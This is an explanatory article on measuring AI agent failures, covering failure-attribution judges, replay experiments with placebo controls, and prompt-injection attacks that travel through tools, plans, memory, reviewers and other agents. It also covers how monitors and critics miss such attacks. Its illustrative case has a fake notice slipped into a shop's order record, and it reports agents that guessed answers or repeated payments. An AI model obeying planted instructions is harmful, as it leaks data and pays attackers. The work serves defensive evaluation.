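Omissions are also hard to detect. A Mistral judge that read 660 transcripts labeled about 99% of the runs failures, although 64 had succeeded. Success depended on the final state of the database, which the transcripts did not show. A monitor that compared the agent's activations with those from successful runs did better. It ranked a failed run as more suspicious than a successful one about 79% of the time.

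Even a fairly good monitor produces many false alarms when failures are rare. One that combined activations with text and tool errors caught 63% of failures while flagging 10% of successful runs. If 50 of 1,000 runs failed, it would flag about 32 of the failures and 95 of the successes, so about three in four alerts would be false. Such a monitor can help a team decide which runs to read first, but it cannot replace reading them.

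### Subtracting what position can explain

Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting a judge's gain over the best rule that uses only a step's position:

gain = accuracy of the judge − accuracy of the best positional rule

The calculation starts with three rules. One always names the first step, one the middle step and one the last. The researchers pick the best rule on a random half of the runs and score it on the other half, so that they don't choose and score a rule on the same runs. They average the results over many such splits, then compute a confidence interval for the gain. When they compare many judges, they also correct for the number of comparisons.

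Always naming the first step is correct on 20 of the 126 short Who&When traces (15.9%). RAFFLES, a reasoning-based method, is correct on 65 (51.6%), a gain of 35.7 percentage points over that baseline. On the τ-bench retail runs, always naming the last step is correct about 96% of the time, so a method that scored 12% has a gain of about −85 points. The table applies the same correction to other published results. *AgenTracer* is a small model trained to diagnose failures, partly on deliberately injected faults, and CHIEF reconstructs a graph of causes.

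| Method | Who&When traces | Accuracy | Best positional rule | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | Short | 51.6% | 15.9% | +35.7 (25 to 46) |
| AgenTracer, given the correct answer | Short | 42.9% | 15.9% | +27.0 (16 to 37) |
| Benchmark's own best method | Short | 25.4% | 15.9% | +9.5 (−1 to 19) |
| CHIEF | Long | 29.3% | 12.1% | +17.2 (2 to 31) |
| AgenTracer | Long | 20.7% | 12.1% | +8.6 (−5 to 21) |
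| Benchmark's own best method | Long | 8.6% | 12.1% | −3.4 (−14 to 7) |

Naagarajan and Streif examined ten published results, six of which clearly beat the positional rule. None of the methods they ran themselves on agent traces did so after correction for multiple comparisons. When a judge's gain over the rule is near zero, its score is no evidence that it understood the trace, though it may still have used it.

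The answer also depends on which rules count as positional. On the short traces, always naming the second step is right 26.0% of the time, which is better than any of the three original rules and slightly better than the benchmark's own best method. RAFFLES still beats this rule by more than 25 points.

Zheng and colleagues report no positional baseline, but their results can be roughly compared with fixed-step rules. Claude Opus 5 scores 50.8% on the short traces, about 25 points above the second-step rule, and 35.7% on the long traces, about 22 points above the best fixed-step rule (13.4%). Both leads are larger than the uncertainty in the model's score, although the rules' scores come from the full benchmark and the model's from part of it. The probe on the smallest Qwen model scores 36.5%, with a 95% interval of about 26% to 49%, so it may have learned little more than which step numbers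 the labels favour. The probe on Qwen 7B scores 47.6%, well above the second-step rule.

Even with a positional correction, a benchmark that uses a single label per trace can also mark a judge wrong for naming a real error, because the label refers to a different one. In TRAIL, a collection of long agent traces, annotators marked more than one error in 81.1% of 143 traces, and the average was about four per trace.

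### Planted errors

Researchers can avoid some of these labelling problems by creating the failures themselves. *Who&When Pro* starts from successful runs. Its software replays a run exactly up to a chosen step, injects an error there and lets the agent continue. The benchmark keeps only runs whose outcome changes from success to failure, according to *ReCast* (2026), a study that trains on the data. This produces 12,326 failed runs with a known faulty step, far more than human annotators could label.

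The injected errors can be recognisable from their wording alone. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that scores each step's reasoning without seeing the task or any other step. It found the faulty step in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, which plays a household text game, and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of smolagents. GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8% of the ALFAgent runs, even though it read the whole trace. In one of those runs, the agent declares a book ready to be placed before it has found one. A person would check that claim against the earlier steps, but the classifier identifies the error without seeing them.

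ALFAgent's traces contain an even simpler clue. After the injected error, the run continues but the software records no more reasoning, so the last step that contains reasoning is the faulty one 99.7% of the time. Two small Qwen models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored 99.7% to 100%, but they had largely learned to find where the reasoning stopped. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, leaving the error itself unchanged, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points. Two commercial models without this training, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, lost at most 9.

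The high score of the word-based classifier is harder to interpret. Some injected errors may be plain enough for a careful reader to spot from that step alone, which would be a legitimate clue, while others may carry signs of the injection process. Xu and Gao's tests do not separate the two. Position also helps identify the faulty step. A rule that always picks the last step or always the second-to-last, chosen separately for each agent system, is right in 51.4% of the benchmark's 6,257 text traces.

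Scores are much lower for errors that agents make on their own than for errors injected by researchers. The classifier by Duan and colleagues found 90.9% of the injected errors in the text traces of *Who&When Pro* but only 27.1% of the natural ones in TraceElephant. Part of the drop comes from other differences between the datasets. TraceElephant runs average 27 steps instead of six, and the classifier trained on about 200 of them instead of several thousand.

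Another benchmark, AFTraj, contains both injected errors and natural failures, which agents produced by themselves, so Xu and Gao could compare methods on each. A word-based classifier and GPT-4.1 tied overall, each finding the error in 50.3% of 163 failed runs. The classifier did better on the 108 injected errors (65.7% to 48.1%), while GPT-4.1 did better on the 55 natural failures (54.5% to 20.0%). The kind of task may explain part of the difference, because every coding failure in the test was injected. Still, a team that chose a debugging tool by the combined score would see no reason to prefer GPT-4.1, even though it was right nearly three times as often on natural failures.

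## Replay experiments: does changing the step change the outcome?

A benchmark label records an annotator's judgement about which step caused a failure, and careful readers can disagree with it. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 labelled runs from Who&When and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of those, the agent had tried several plans in turn, and each attempt could contain its own mistake. A replay experiment tests the judgement by going back to just before a step, changing the action and letting the same agent continue. If the run then succeeds, the correction worked, regardless of which step an annotator would have blamed.

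After a step is changed, the agent has to continue live, because one different action can lead to a completely different run. *The Replay Gap* (2026) measured this by switching to another model partway through recorded runs. After an early switch, scoring the new model against the old log would have meant judging 92–97% of its later decisions in situations it never faced when run live.

### The placebo

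A success after the change is not enough, since the agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, therefore compare every correction with a placebo. They restore the same state, repeat the agent's original action, and let it continue with fresh random choices. They call the difference in success rates causal repair:

ρ̂(t, a′) = (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σⱼ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

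Here t is the chosen step, aₜ is the original action and a′ is its replacement. Yⱼ is 1 if the j-th continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails. Canale and Soulis run k = 5 continuations for each term and give the result in percentage points, so a score can range from −100 to +100.

Suppose again that the agent in the kettle run misreads the policy one time in four. If a diagnoser blames the plan at step 2 and substitutes an equally good one, about 75% of the new runs succeed. About 75% of the placebo runs, which keep the old plan, also succeed, so the score is near zero. If the diagnoser instead corrects the note at step 5, nearly every new run succeeds, while nearly every placebo run, which repeats the faulty note, fails, so the score is close to +100. Causal Agent Replay needs a separate rule to exclude harmless early steps like the plan, but subtracting the placebo's success rate excludes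 them without one.

### A simulated back office

ReplayRCA, published in October 2026, is a benchmark for models that diagnose failed runs. The runs take place in OpsWorld, a simulation of an online shop's back office with orders, refunds, policy documents, support tickets and three warehouses. Its agents have 15 basic tools and handle late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. The tasks contain traps, such as an outdated policy beside the current one, or a dully titled memo that changes the promised delivery dates. In the hardest tasks, some facts appear only in images. A program compares the shop's final records with the correct ones, to the cent, so no model has to judge the outcome.

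OpsWorld always returns the same result for the same action in the same state, so the software can restore any point in a run by repeating the recorded actions from the start. Before it changes anything, it checks that every tool result matches the recording exactly.

To find failures worth diagnosing, Canale and Soulis had small models make 792 first attempts at the harder tasks. Of these, 124 were clean failures, in which the agent finished but got something wrong. The researchers gave each of those tasks two more attempts and kept the 78 cases in which the agent failed at least twice in three attempts. Five times per run, they restored the run at its first irreversible action, such as a refund, repeated that action, and let the agent continue. They dropped every run that recovered more than once, which left 62 failures with an average of 66 steps.

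Exactly half of the clean failures passed this selection. It makes the scores easier to interpret, but they apply to mistakes an agent makes repeatedly, not to occasional ones. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also produced 41 of the 62 failures.

### One failed run and thirteen diagnoses

Each diagnosing model receives the task, the list of tools and the full trace. It is told that the run failed but not why. It must choose one step and one replacement action, and it cannot send the agent any advice.

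In one of the runs, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It issued a series of refunds, sent the customer an e-mail at step 43 and finished at step 44. The refunds were correct, but the e-mail lacked required content. The thirteen models gave these answers:

| Diagnosing models | Step | Replacement action | Successes after the change | Successes with the placebo | Causal repair |
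|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models, including Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra | 43 | Send a different e-mail | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6 Luna | 43 | Send a different e-mail | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34 | Look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

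For the seven models in the top row, the score is 5/5 − 1/5 = 0.8, or +80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the run worse by replacing a correct refund with a wrong one that the agent could not reverse, so every continuation failed. The placebo at step 42 repeated the correct refund and let the agent rewrite its e-mail, which was enough for three of five tries to succeed. Gemini's score is 0/5 − 3/5 = −0.6, or −60 points.

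A change at either step 34 or step 43 can repair this run, so a single label would reject a working diagnosis.

### Results on all 62 failures

Grok 4.7 had the highest average causal repair at +51.3 points (95% interval +40 to +63), and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest at +32.3. The order in between means little, because none of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The four Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Haiku's score rose to +47.4 at its highest setting.

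Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. A diagnoser can change only one action, so runs with several independent mistakes may be impossible to repair. The average causal repair was +13.4 for the 13 runs whose final records contained at least three kinds of error, compared with +73.5 for runs in which the agent had only omitted a refund and failed to send a complete e-mail.

When the researchers picked steps at random and repeated the agent's own actions, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without a placebo, this diagnoser would have appeared to repair more than a quarter of the failures, even though it changed nothing. After subtracting the placebo, its score was −0.6.

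The last-step shortcut that Naagarajan and Streif found in label-based tests does not work in replay experiments. When Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol choose the last step of every run but left it free to choose the action, its score fell by 17.1 points, from +45.2 to +28.1. The score stayed positive because some runs needed only one more action at the end to succeed. When models chose the last step without being told to, their corrections succeeded 90% of the time.

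Canale and Soulis also argue that agreeing with other models about which step is faulty is different from being able to repair it. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often, choosing the same step as most other models in 87% of runs, but ranked eighth in causal repair. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between agreement and repair was 0.43. This is weak evidence for their point, because the repair rankings from two random halves of the failures correlated at only 0.47.

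### Preventing a failure as it happens

In ReplayRCA's live test, a supervising model receives each irreversible action before the agent carries it out. It may replace one action per run, and it is not given any indication of whether the run is heading for failure. Five models supervised 87 runs, 25 of which would have succeeded without help.

GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it diagnosed the 62 failures afterwards but only +30.6 when it supervised the same runs live. In 81% of its live interventions on failing runs, it made the agent read something, often early on, and the agent could still make its mistake later. The three other models that took both tests showed no clear difference between the two. Explaining a failure and preventing it can therefore be different skills, though the evidence so far comes from one model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open model, was one of the two best supervisors.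 The kitchen shop could not choose a model to check refunds before payment based only on how well candidates explain old failures.

### When a stronger agent fails

Canale and Soulis hoped to keep the benchmark difficult by collecting new failures from better agents. They tried this with Qwen 3.8 Flash, which passed about 92% of its 210 first attempts at late-delivery tasks. Only three of its failures were repeatable under the rule of two failures in three attempts. When they restored those three runs and repeated the original action, the agent succeeded in 60%, 80% and 80% of the continuations, so none of the three was usable. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had produced 21 usable failures on 20 of the same tasks.

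If this pattern holds, better agents will fail less often and less predictably, so replay experiments will need more runs. When the placebo succeeds 80% of the time, even a perfect correction can raise the success rate by only 20 percentage points. Suppose a change to the refund agent's prompt raises its success rate on some type of ticket from 80% to 90%. Five continuations of one failed run would give a developer almost no evidence of this improvement. An 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level would require about 200 runs with each prompt.

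However, the pilot covered only one stronger agent and one kind of task. People tend to give better agents harder work, such as the banking tasks in τ-Knowledge, and repeatable failures may appear there instead.

### Does the restored run match the original?

OpsWorld was designed to be easy to restore. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) tests replay in a less convenient environment, AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps that an agent operates by writing code. Liu and Lu reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs without using a model. A run passed their strict check if all its printed output, database changes and test results matched the original in two separate replays.

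Only 42 of the 71 runs passed, but 68 did when the researchers reset the random-number generator before each interaction. Most of the mismatches without the reset were minor. In 25 runs, the first difference was the printed expiry time of a login token, and at least 24 of those runs still ended with the same database contents and test result. However, a live agent would read the changed text and might react to it.

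Passing the strict check did not guarantee a faithful copy either. A restored run can differ in hidden state, meaning anything that affects later behaviour but is missing from the comparison. In one AppWorld run, the agent's code logged in 20 times. Each login returns a token, a string that proves who the user is, and part of the token depends on a random number. The 20 logins produced 20 different tokens without the reset, but the same token every time with it. Both versions passed the strict check because the code had printed only the first token.

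Liu and Lu then added the same short program to the end of each version. It logged out with the current token, then tried to change a playlist with the first token. The first token still worked where the two tokens differed, but where they were identical, logging out had cancelled it and the app rejected the request. A developer testing a repair that involved logging out could get opposite results from two replays that had both passed.

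Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found a similar gap in their own snapshots of 24 states in an environment where tools sometimes fail at random. Restored copies of each state always matched one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved it, every copy matched the original.

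A developer who only compares restored copies with each other would miss this error. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want anyone who explains a failure by replay to measure and publish how often the restored run agrees with the original. In their experiment the final score never changed, but a fixed program rather than a model chose the actions, so it is still unclear how much the mismatches matter in practice.

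The problem is even harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lost in Recovery* that a configuration file can change while the screenshot stays identical. They therefore test a restored state by repeating the remaining actions of a successful run and checking that the task still succeeds.

### Repairing failed runs by replay

Other researchers use replay to repair failures as well as to test diagnoses. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares six ways to repair 536 failed runs on web tasks from three multi-agent frameworks. Three methods restart the whole task, up to three times. The other three make a single attempt, which replays the recorded run up to a chosen step, adds an instruction there and lets the agents continue.

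| Method | Attempts | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Start again with no feedback | Up to 3 | 6.90% |
| Start again after self-reflection | Up to 3 | 4.29% |
| Start again with advice from a critic agent | Up to 3 | 3.73% |
| Intervene at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Intervene at a suspicious step, with specific guidance | 1 | 20.15% |

The best method uses fixed rules and a judge model to find a step with visible symptoms, such as an unresolved error or an action that contradicts the plan. It then tells the agents what to correct. The experiment does not separate the benefit of choosing a good step from the benefit of specific guidance. Reflection and criticism did no better than starting again, probably because they worked from the failed final output, with little information linking it to an early mistake.

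Luan and colleagues also reran 54 successful runs three times each at temperature zero, and 85 of the 162 new runs failed. A rerun can also pass without anything having been fixed. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. The agents never found the necessary weather data, but in one rerun they answered 30%, acknowledging that they had relied on general patterns. The benchmark accepted this guess, so the run counted as repaired.

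In *DoVer*, Ma and colleagues edit a plan or an instruction at a suspected step and resume the run from there. With GPT-4o, 17.6% of the edited runs succeeded on two harder sets of research and web tasks, 27.5% on an easier set, and 49.0% on mathematics problems. The study does not correct for runs that might have recovered without the edit. Depending on the task set, 29% to 67% of the tests were inconclusive, often because the agents could not carry out the new instruction. In one run, a web-browsing agent was instructed to jump to the bottom of an article, but it had no tool for that and scrolled down a single page. Adding the tool and improving PDF handling made it possible to repair three of the inconclusive cases.

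*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) reports repairing 42.7% of 1,299 failures by replacing single steps, but on three of its four benchmarks the changed runs were not executed, and a model predicted how they would end. Repairs were executed only on the programming problems, where the method fixed 41.2% of failures, compared with 80.3% when a model revised its own answer. *VERSE* (2026), which replays coding agents, is stricter and counts a repair only if a second replay also succeeds.

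Resuming a failed task partway through can work better than starting over, even without an exact diagnosis. Bang and colleagues took desktop tasks that an agent had failed and let it resume from different points. Resuming one step before the apparent error succeeded more often than starting over, but the advantage shrank as the agent was given more tries.

### What replay cannot rewind

A replay can restore an agent's earlier records without undoing its payments or sent e-mails, so an agent that has lost its record of a payment may pay again. In a test in *ACRFence* (2026), agents restored after completing an irreversible action repeated it in all ten trials, while agents that were never restored did not. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) found no general mechanism that ties payments, messages and other outside effects to an agent's saved states.

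Websites also change between the original run and the replay. In one run that Luan and colleagues replayed, Wikipedia answered the original request but rejected the repeated one because it came too soon after others. Coding agents are among the easier agents to replay, because a developer can start each replay in a fresh container (an isolated copy of the software environment) with the original version of the code.

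For other agents, replaying part of a run is often safer. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) lets a developer reuse some recorded results and run other parts live with new code. The kitchen shop could replay the model's recorded request for an $84 card refund and check that an updated refund tool, connected to a test account, rejects it. It could repeat this check after every software change. Chawla and Koul tried the approach on six incidents with simulated model calls, and their tests distinguished faulty code from corrected code in all six.

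A developer can also replay a single decision. In *Beyond Skill Evolution*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) keep the run fixed up to one point, edit only what the model receives there, and compare samples of its next action without carrying any out. With the kettle run, a developer could add the policy document to the reviewer's context at step 7 and sample 20 reviews. No money would move, and the developer would learn whether the reviewer catches the mistake when it has the right document. The test would not show what the agent does after the review.

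Even a replay that works perfectly may not identify the original cause. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy repairs the run, but so does correcting the refund, and either change meets their scoring criterion. In the kettle run, replacing the card refund at step 6 with store credit would produce the right outcome for this customer, but the agent could still misread the policy for the next person who returns an opened kettle. To find out whether the policy's wording caused the error, the shop would have to change it and test the agent on many such tickets.

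## Attack experiments: how one malicious text spreads through an agent

Attack experiments start from a known cause, unlike replay experiments, which start from a failed run and search for the cause. Researchers plant a short text in something the agent will read, let the agent run, and record what it does. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent follows the planted instructions.

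To see how one text can travel through every pattern, suppose the kitchen shop has extended its refund agent. The agent now saves notes from finished tickets and searches them when it handles new ones. It also reports each refund to a second agent, which keeps the shop's accounts and can make payments. An attacker orders a whisk and enters a fake internal notice in the delivery instructions field that the shop now refunds opened goods to the customer's card.

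### Entry through a tool

The notice reaches the model when the order lookup returns the delivery instructions along with the price and date. The lookup works correctly, but a stranger wrote part of the record. Developers who give a model tools tend not to expect this, because they assume that a tool's result is information about the world.

*AgentDojo* (2024) tests this kind of entry with 97 realistic tasks and 629 attack cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the agent works in a simulated office, bank, travel service or team chat. Each case pairs a user's task, such as summarising unread e-mails, with an attacker's task, such as sending the user's calendar to an outside server. The attack text appears where a stranger's text normally would, such as in the body of an e-mail. Ordinary code checks whether the attack succeeded, for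 example whether a message was sent or money was transferred. The benchmark also asks the agent directly to do the attacker's task, because an agent too weak to do it would otherwise look secure.

AgentDyn, which *PI-Hunter* (2026) describes as an extension of AgentDojo, has 60 harder user tasks and 560 attack cases. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that AgentDyn's workflows are longer and that some of the outside text contains instructions the agent needs to do its job. An agent that ignored every instruction in a tool result would be safe on AgentDyn but would fail the tasks that depend on those instructions.

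*AutoDojo* (2026), a generative successor to AgentDojo, sorts AgentDyn's 60 user tasks by how much the user leaves open. The user leaves the action itself open in 12 tasks, leaves some detail of it open in 30, and leaves nothing open in 18. So in 42 tasks the agent has to work out part of what to do, often from text that an attacker could have written.

The notice could also arrive in a tool description. The harness sends the description of every available tool with each model call, next to the shop's instructions, on the assumption that the developer wrote it or at least read it. If the shop installs a courier's parcel-tracking tool and someone later edits the description on the courier's server, the edited text reaches the model before any ticket does, even in runs that never use the tool. AgentDojo plants its attacks in data such as e-mails and files, so a good score there is no evidence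 that an agent is safe against a poisoned description.

### Into the plan

If the agent revises its plan after the lookup, the notice can become a step: "Apply the new returns rule and refund to card." The instruction is now in the model's own words, and the steps that follow will look correct, as with any faulty plan.

*Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) injected instructions into the planning phase of three kinds of agent loop. The attack succeeded 50% of the time against ReAct, in which the model writes a short thought before each action, and about 64% of the time against Reflexion, in which the model reviews its earlier attempts. In its written thought, the agent often described the injected action as odd before carrying it out. Tree-of-Thoughts, which compares several possible plans, was about as vulnerable as Reflexion because the attacker had contaminated the prompt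 that started every branch, leaving no clean plan for comparison.

These rates apply only to an attacker who can already write into the planning phase. When the researchers planted the instructions in tool output instead, the success rate was low, because the planner did not simply copy them into the plan. For the shop, if one planted notice in fifty reached the plan and 64% of those led to a payment, the overall rate would be about 1.3%.

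*PlanGuard* (2026) points out that a planner shown only the user's request cannot pick up instructions from a tool result. But the refund agent's request comes from a stranger, so the request itself can contain malicious instructions.

### Into memory

After closing the ticket, the agent saves a note: "Opened goods now qualify for card refunds." A week later, an honest customer returns a used kettle, and the agent finds the note and refunds the customer's card. The attack works because the agent relies on its saved notes, as it must for memory to be useful. The trace of the kettle run shows an ordinary ticket and a note in the shop's own style. The malicious text is in a different run, so a developer has to know where each note came from to find it.

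*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tested such delayed attacks on the agent harnesses Claude Code and OpenClaw, both running the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The researchers planted a rule in the agent's memory, gave the agent harmless question-answering tasks, and then sent a prompt meant to trigger the rule. Even after many of these tasks, the agent could still retrieve the rule and leak private information.

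An agent may save a malicious instruction without acting on it, so *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) measures the two stages separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved the planted text in none of 100 runs, which puts the true rate below about 3.7% with 95% confidence. In a smaller test through a different service, it saved a record in one of 10 runs, but that record was a warning.

Other models did save the text. When the researchers removed these models' tool for recalling stored facts, the attack failed in all 40 runs in one harness. In another harness, GPT-5.1 found the planted text through document search instead, and the attack succeeded 74.7% of the time. One of the few differences between the two harnesses was a sentence in the second that discouraged the model from asking clarifying questions. A developer who tests a model in one harness therefore learns little about how it will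 behave in another.

Some web agents also keep their current plan in memory, where an attacker may be able to change it. *Context manipulation attacks* (2025) tests this with 60 tasks, each run five times. In some of the tasks, the attacker alters the memory to slant the agent's answer to an opinion question or make it advertise an unrelated product, rather than to steal something.

### Past the reviewer

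A review helps only if the reviewer has some information the attacker did not influence. The shop's reviewer sees the false rule whether it reads the order record, which contains the false notice, or only the agent's working note, as in the kettle run, so the refund appears to follow the rules. A reviewer with the real policy document could spot the contradiction, if it trusted the document over the notice.

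*PlanFlip* (2026) tests a system with a planner, a critic that checks the plan, and an executor that carries it out. It compares nine models with and without the critic, using four types of attack on the planning phase and 20 runs for each model and attack. Without the critic, every attack succeeded on every model. With the critic, success rates ranged from 4% to 69%, and GPT-5 was near the top at 68%.

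A 100% rate for all nine models probably means that the executor carries out any plan it receives. If so, the experiment measures how well a critic stops a bad plan, not how often an outsider could cause one. The 4% rate belongs to GPT-4o, which also had a stealth score of 0.96, and *PlanFlip* attributes that combination to a blind spot in the underlying model. A critic using the same model as the planner is likely to share its blind spots, so a low success rate does not prove that the critic noticed the attack.

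Reflection can also be part of a model's training. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on attacked runs together with written reflections about what the agent might have done wrong. When the model was trained on the same runs without the reflections, 60.0% of attacks from an attacker trained against it succeeded, whether or not it reasoned before acting. Training on reflections that only restated the goal and pointed out the injection also gave less protection than the full method. But this kind of reflection changes the model, so the result is weak evidence about adding a separate review call.

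None of these experiments switches planning, memory and review on and off in the same agent. Testing every combination would take eight versions of the agent, each with attacks designed for its own weak points. The experiments therefore cannot show how much risk comes from combining the patterns. They do show that some patterns add risk and others reduce it. Memory makes delayed attacks possible, while a critic or a written thought before each action stops some attacks that would otherwise succeed.

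### On to the next agent

The refund agent now reports to the accounts agent: "Refund paid under the new rule for opened goods. Please correct earlier cases." The accounts agent has never seen the whisk order, so it has no way to tell that the instruction originally came from a customer. Dividing work among agents saves effort because each can accept the others' results without repeating their work, but it also lets an outsider's text carry the same authority as a message from another agent.

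*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes one version of this, called control-flow hijacking. The attack influences which agent acts next and what it does by targeting the information that agents use to coordinate, such as a report on how a subtask went, whereas an ordinary injection targets the reasoning of a single agent. Testing each agent on its own would miss this weakness. The victim is a user who has only asked the system to work with a web page or a local file. Triedman and colleagues found that hijacking succeeded against the same models and frameworks on which earlier attacks had failed.

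Newer models can be much more careful with messages from other agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an agent with a browsing task finds a message board full of improper requests, such as requests for private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% and followed the instructions in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% does not represent ordinary use. The agents also had no reason to trust the board, whereas the accounts agent normally has to act on the refund agent's messages.

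### Success rates for current models

The most widely reported test of current models is a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in attacking AI agents. The benchmark reuses competition attacks that worked on several models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one competition, which Gray Swan organised with AI companies and government institutes. A second test, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, adds attacks to long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The table combines FrontierBreach results with Gray Swan benchmark figures from OpenAI and from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1.

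| Model | Gray Swan, 1 attempt | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | FrontierBreach (95% margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 10.0% (±4.2) |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% | 7.6% (±3.8) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 27.0% | 33.3% (±6.7) |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | – | 2.4% (±2.2) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | – | 4.3% (±2.9) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | – | 10.0% (±4.2) |
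| Grok 4.7 | – | – | 33.3% (±6.7) |
| Grok 4.5 | – | – | 91.4% (±4.0) |

The choice of model clearly makes a large difference. Smaller gaps between models are less meaningful, and the two tests rank Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra in opposite orders. Both sources also have an interest in the results. Anthropic and OpenAI report on their own products, while PromptArmor is a security vendor that promotes its benchmark as having the highest success rates on leading models.

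The success rate of attacks also depends on the kind of task. Most successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in the Gray Swan test came when it operated a computer through the screen, where 4.1% succeeded within 15 attempts. The rate was 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use, the task closest to what the refund agent does.

### One per cent, a hundred times

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

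P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). In OpenAI's own tests of indirect attacks, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the remaining 0.21% success rate, an attacker still has about an 88% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. An attacker could make that many attempts because opening a ticket with the kitchen shop is free and the same paragraph can be sent to a thousand shops.

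TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that these percentages describe attempts in a test environment, not the probability of a real breach. Real attempts are also not independent, and measured success rises more slowly than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on an older model succeeded 4.7% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts 38% success within 10 attempts and 99% within 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

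The main reason is that successful attacks cluster in a few situations, much as an agent's errors can cluster in a few difficult tickets. If attacks succeed 10% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine, the average is 1% per attempt, but no number of attempts will break more than a tenth of the scenarios. For a shop whose agent falls in the vulnerable tenth, at least one of 100 attempts will almost certainly succeed. The average can therefore understate the risk to the shops that attackers will end up choosing.

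Attack success rates for the same model can vary widely between settings. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

### Better attackers, higher rates

The Gray Swan benchmark uses a fixed list of attacks, most written against other models. Anthropic warns that such lists can give a false sense of security, so it also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its results. Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. In 2026 Gray Swan built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the results for three models with reasoning on and without Anthropic's additional injection safeguards.

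| Model | First attacker: attempts that succeeded | First attacker: scenarios broken | Stronger attacker: attempts that succeeded | Stronger attacker: scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 resisted about 97% of attempts by the first attacker but only about 9% by a stronger one in the same scenarios. It looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker and less safe against the second. An attack success rate therefore depends on both the model and the attacker, and it can become outdated when someone builds a better attacker.

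The Fable 5.1 figures also depend on a second model. When a classifier detects a possible cybersecurity risk, the harness passes the request to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In both coding tests, attacks succeeded only on requests passed to Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself in the first test and 2,826 in the second, and no attack on those succeeded. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks in the diverted requests, which weren't selected at random and may have been more dangerous. A customer who sends a request to Fable 5.1 is exposed to the weaknesses of both models.

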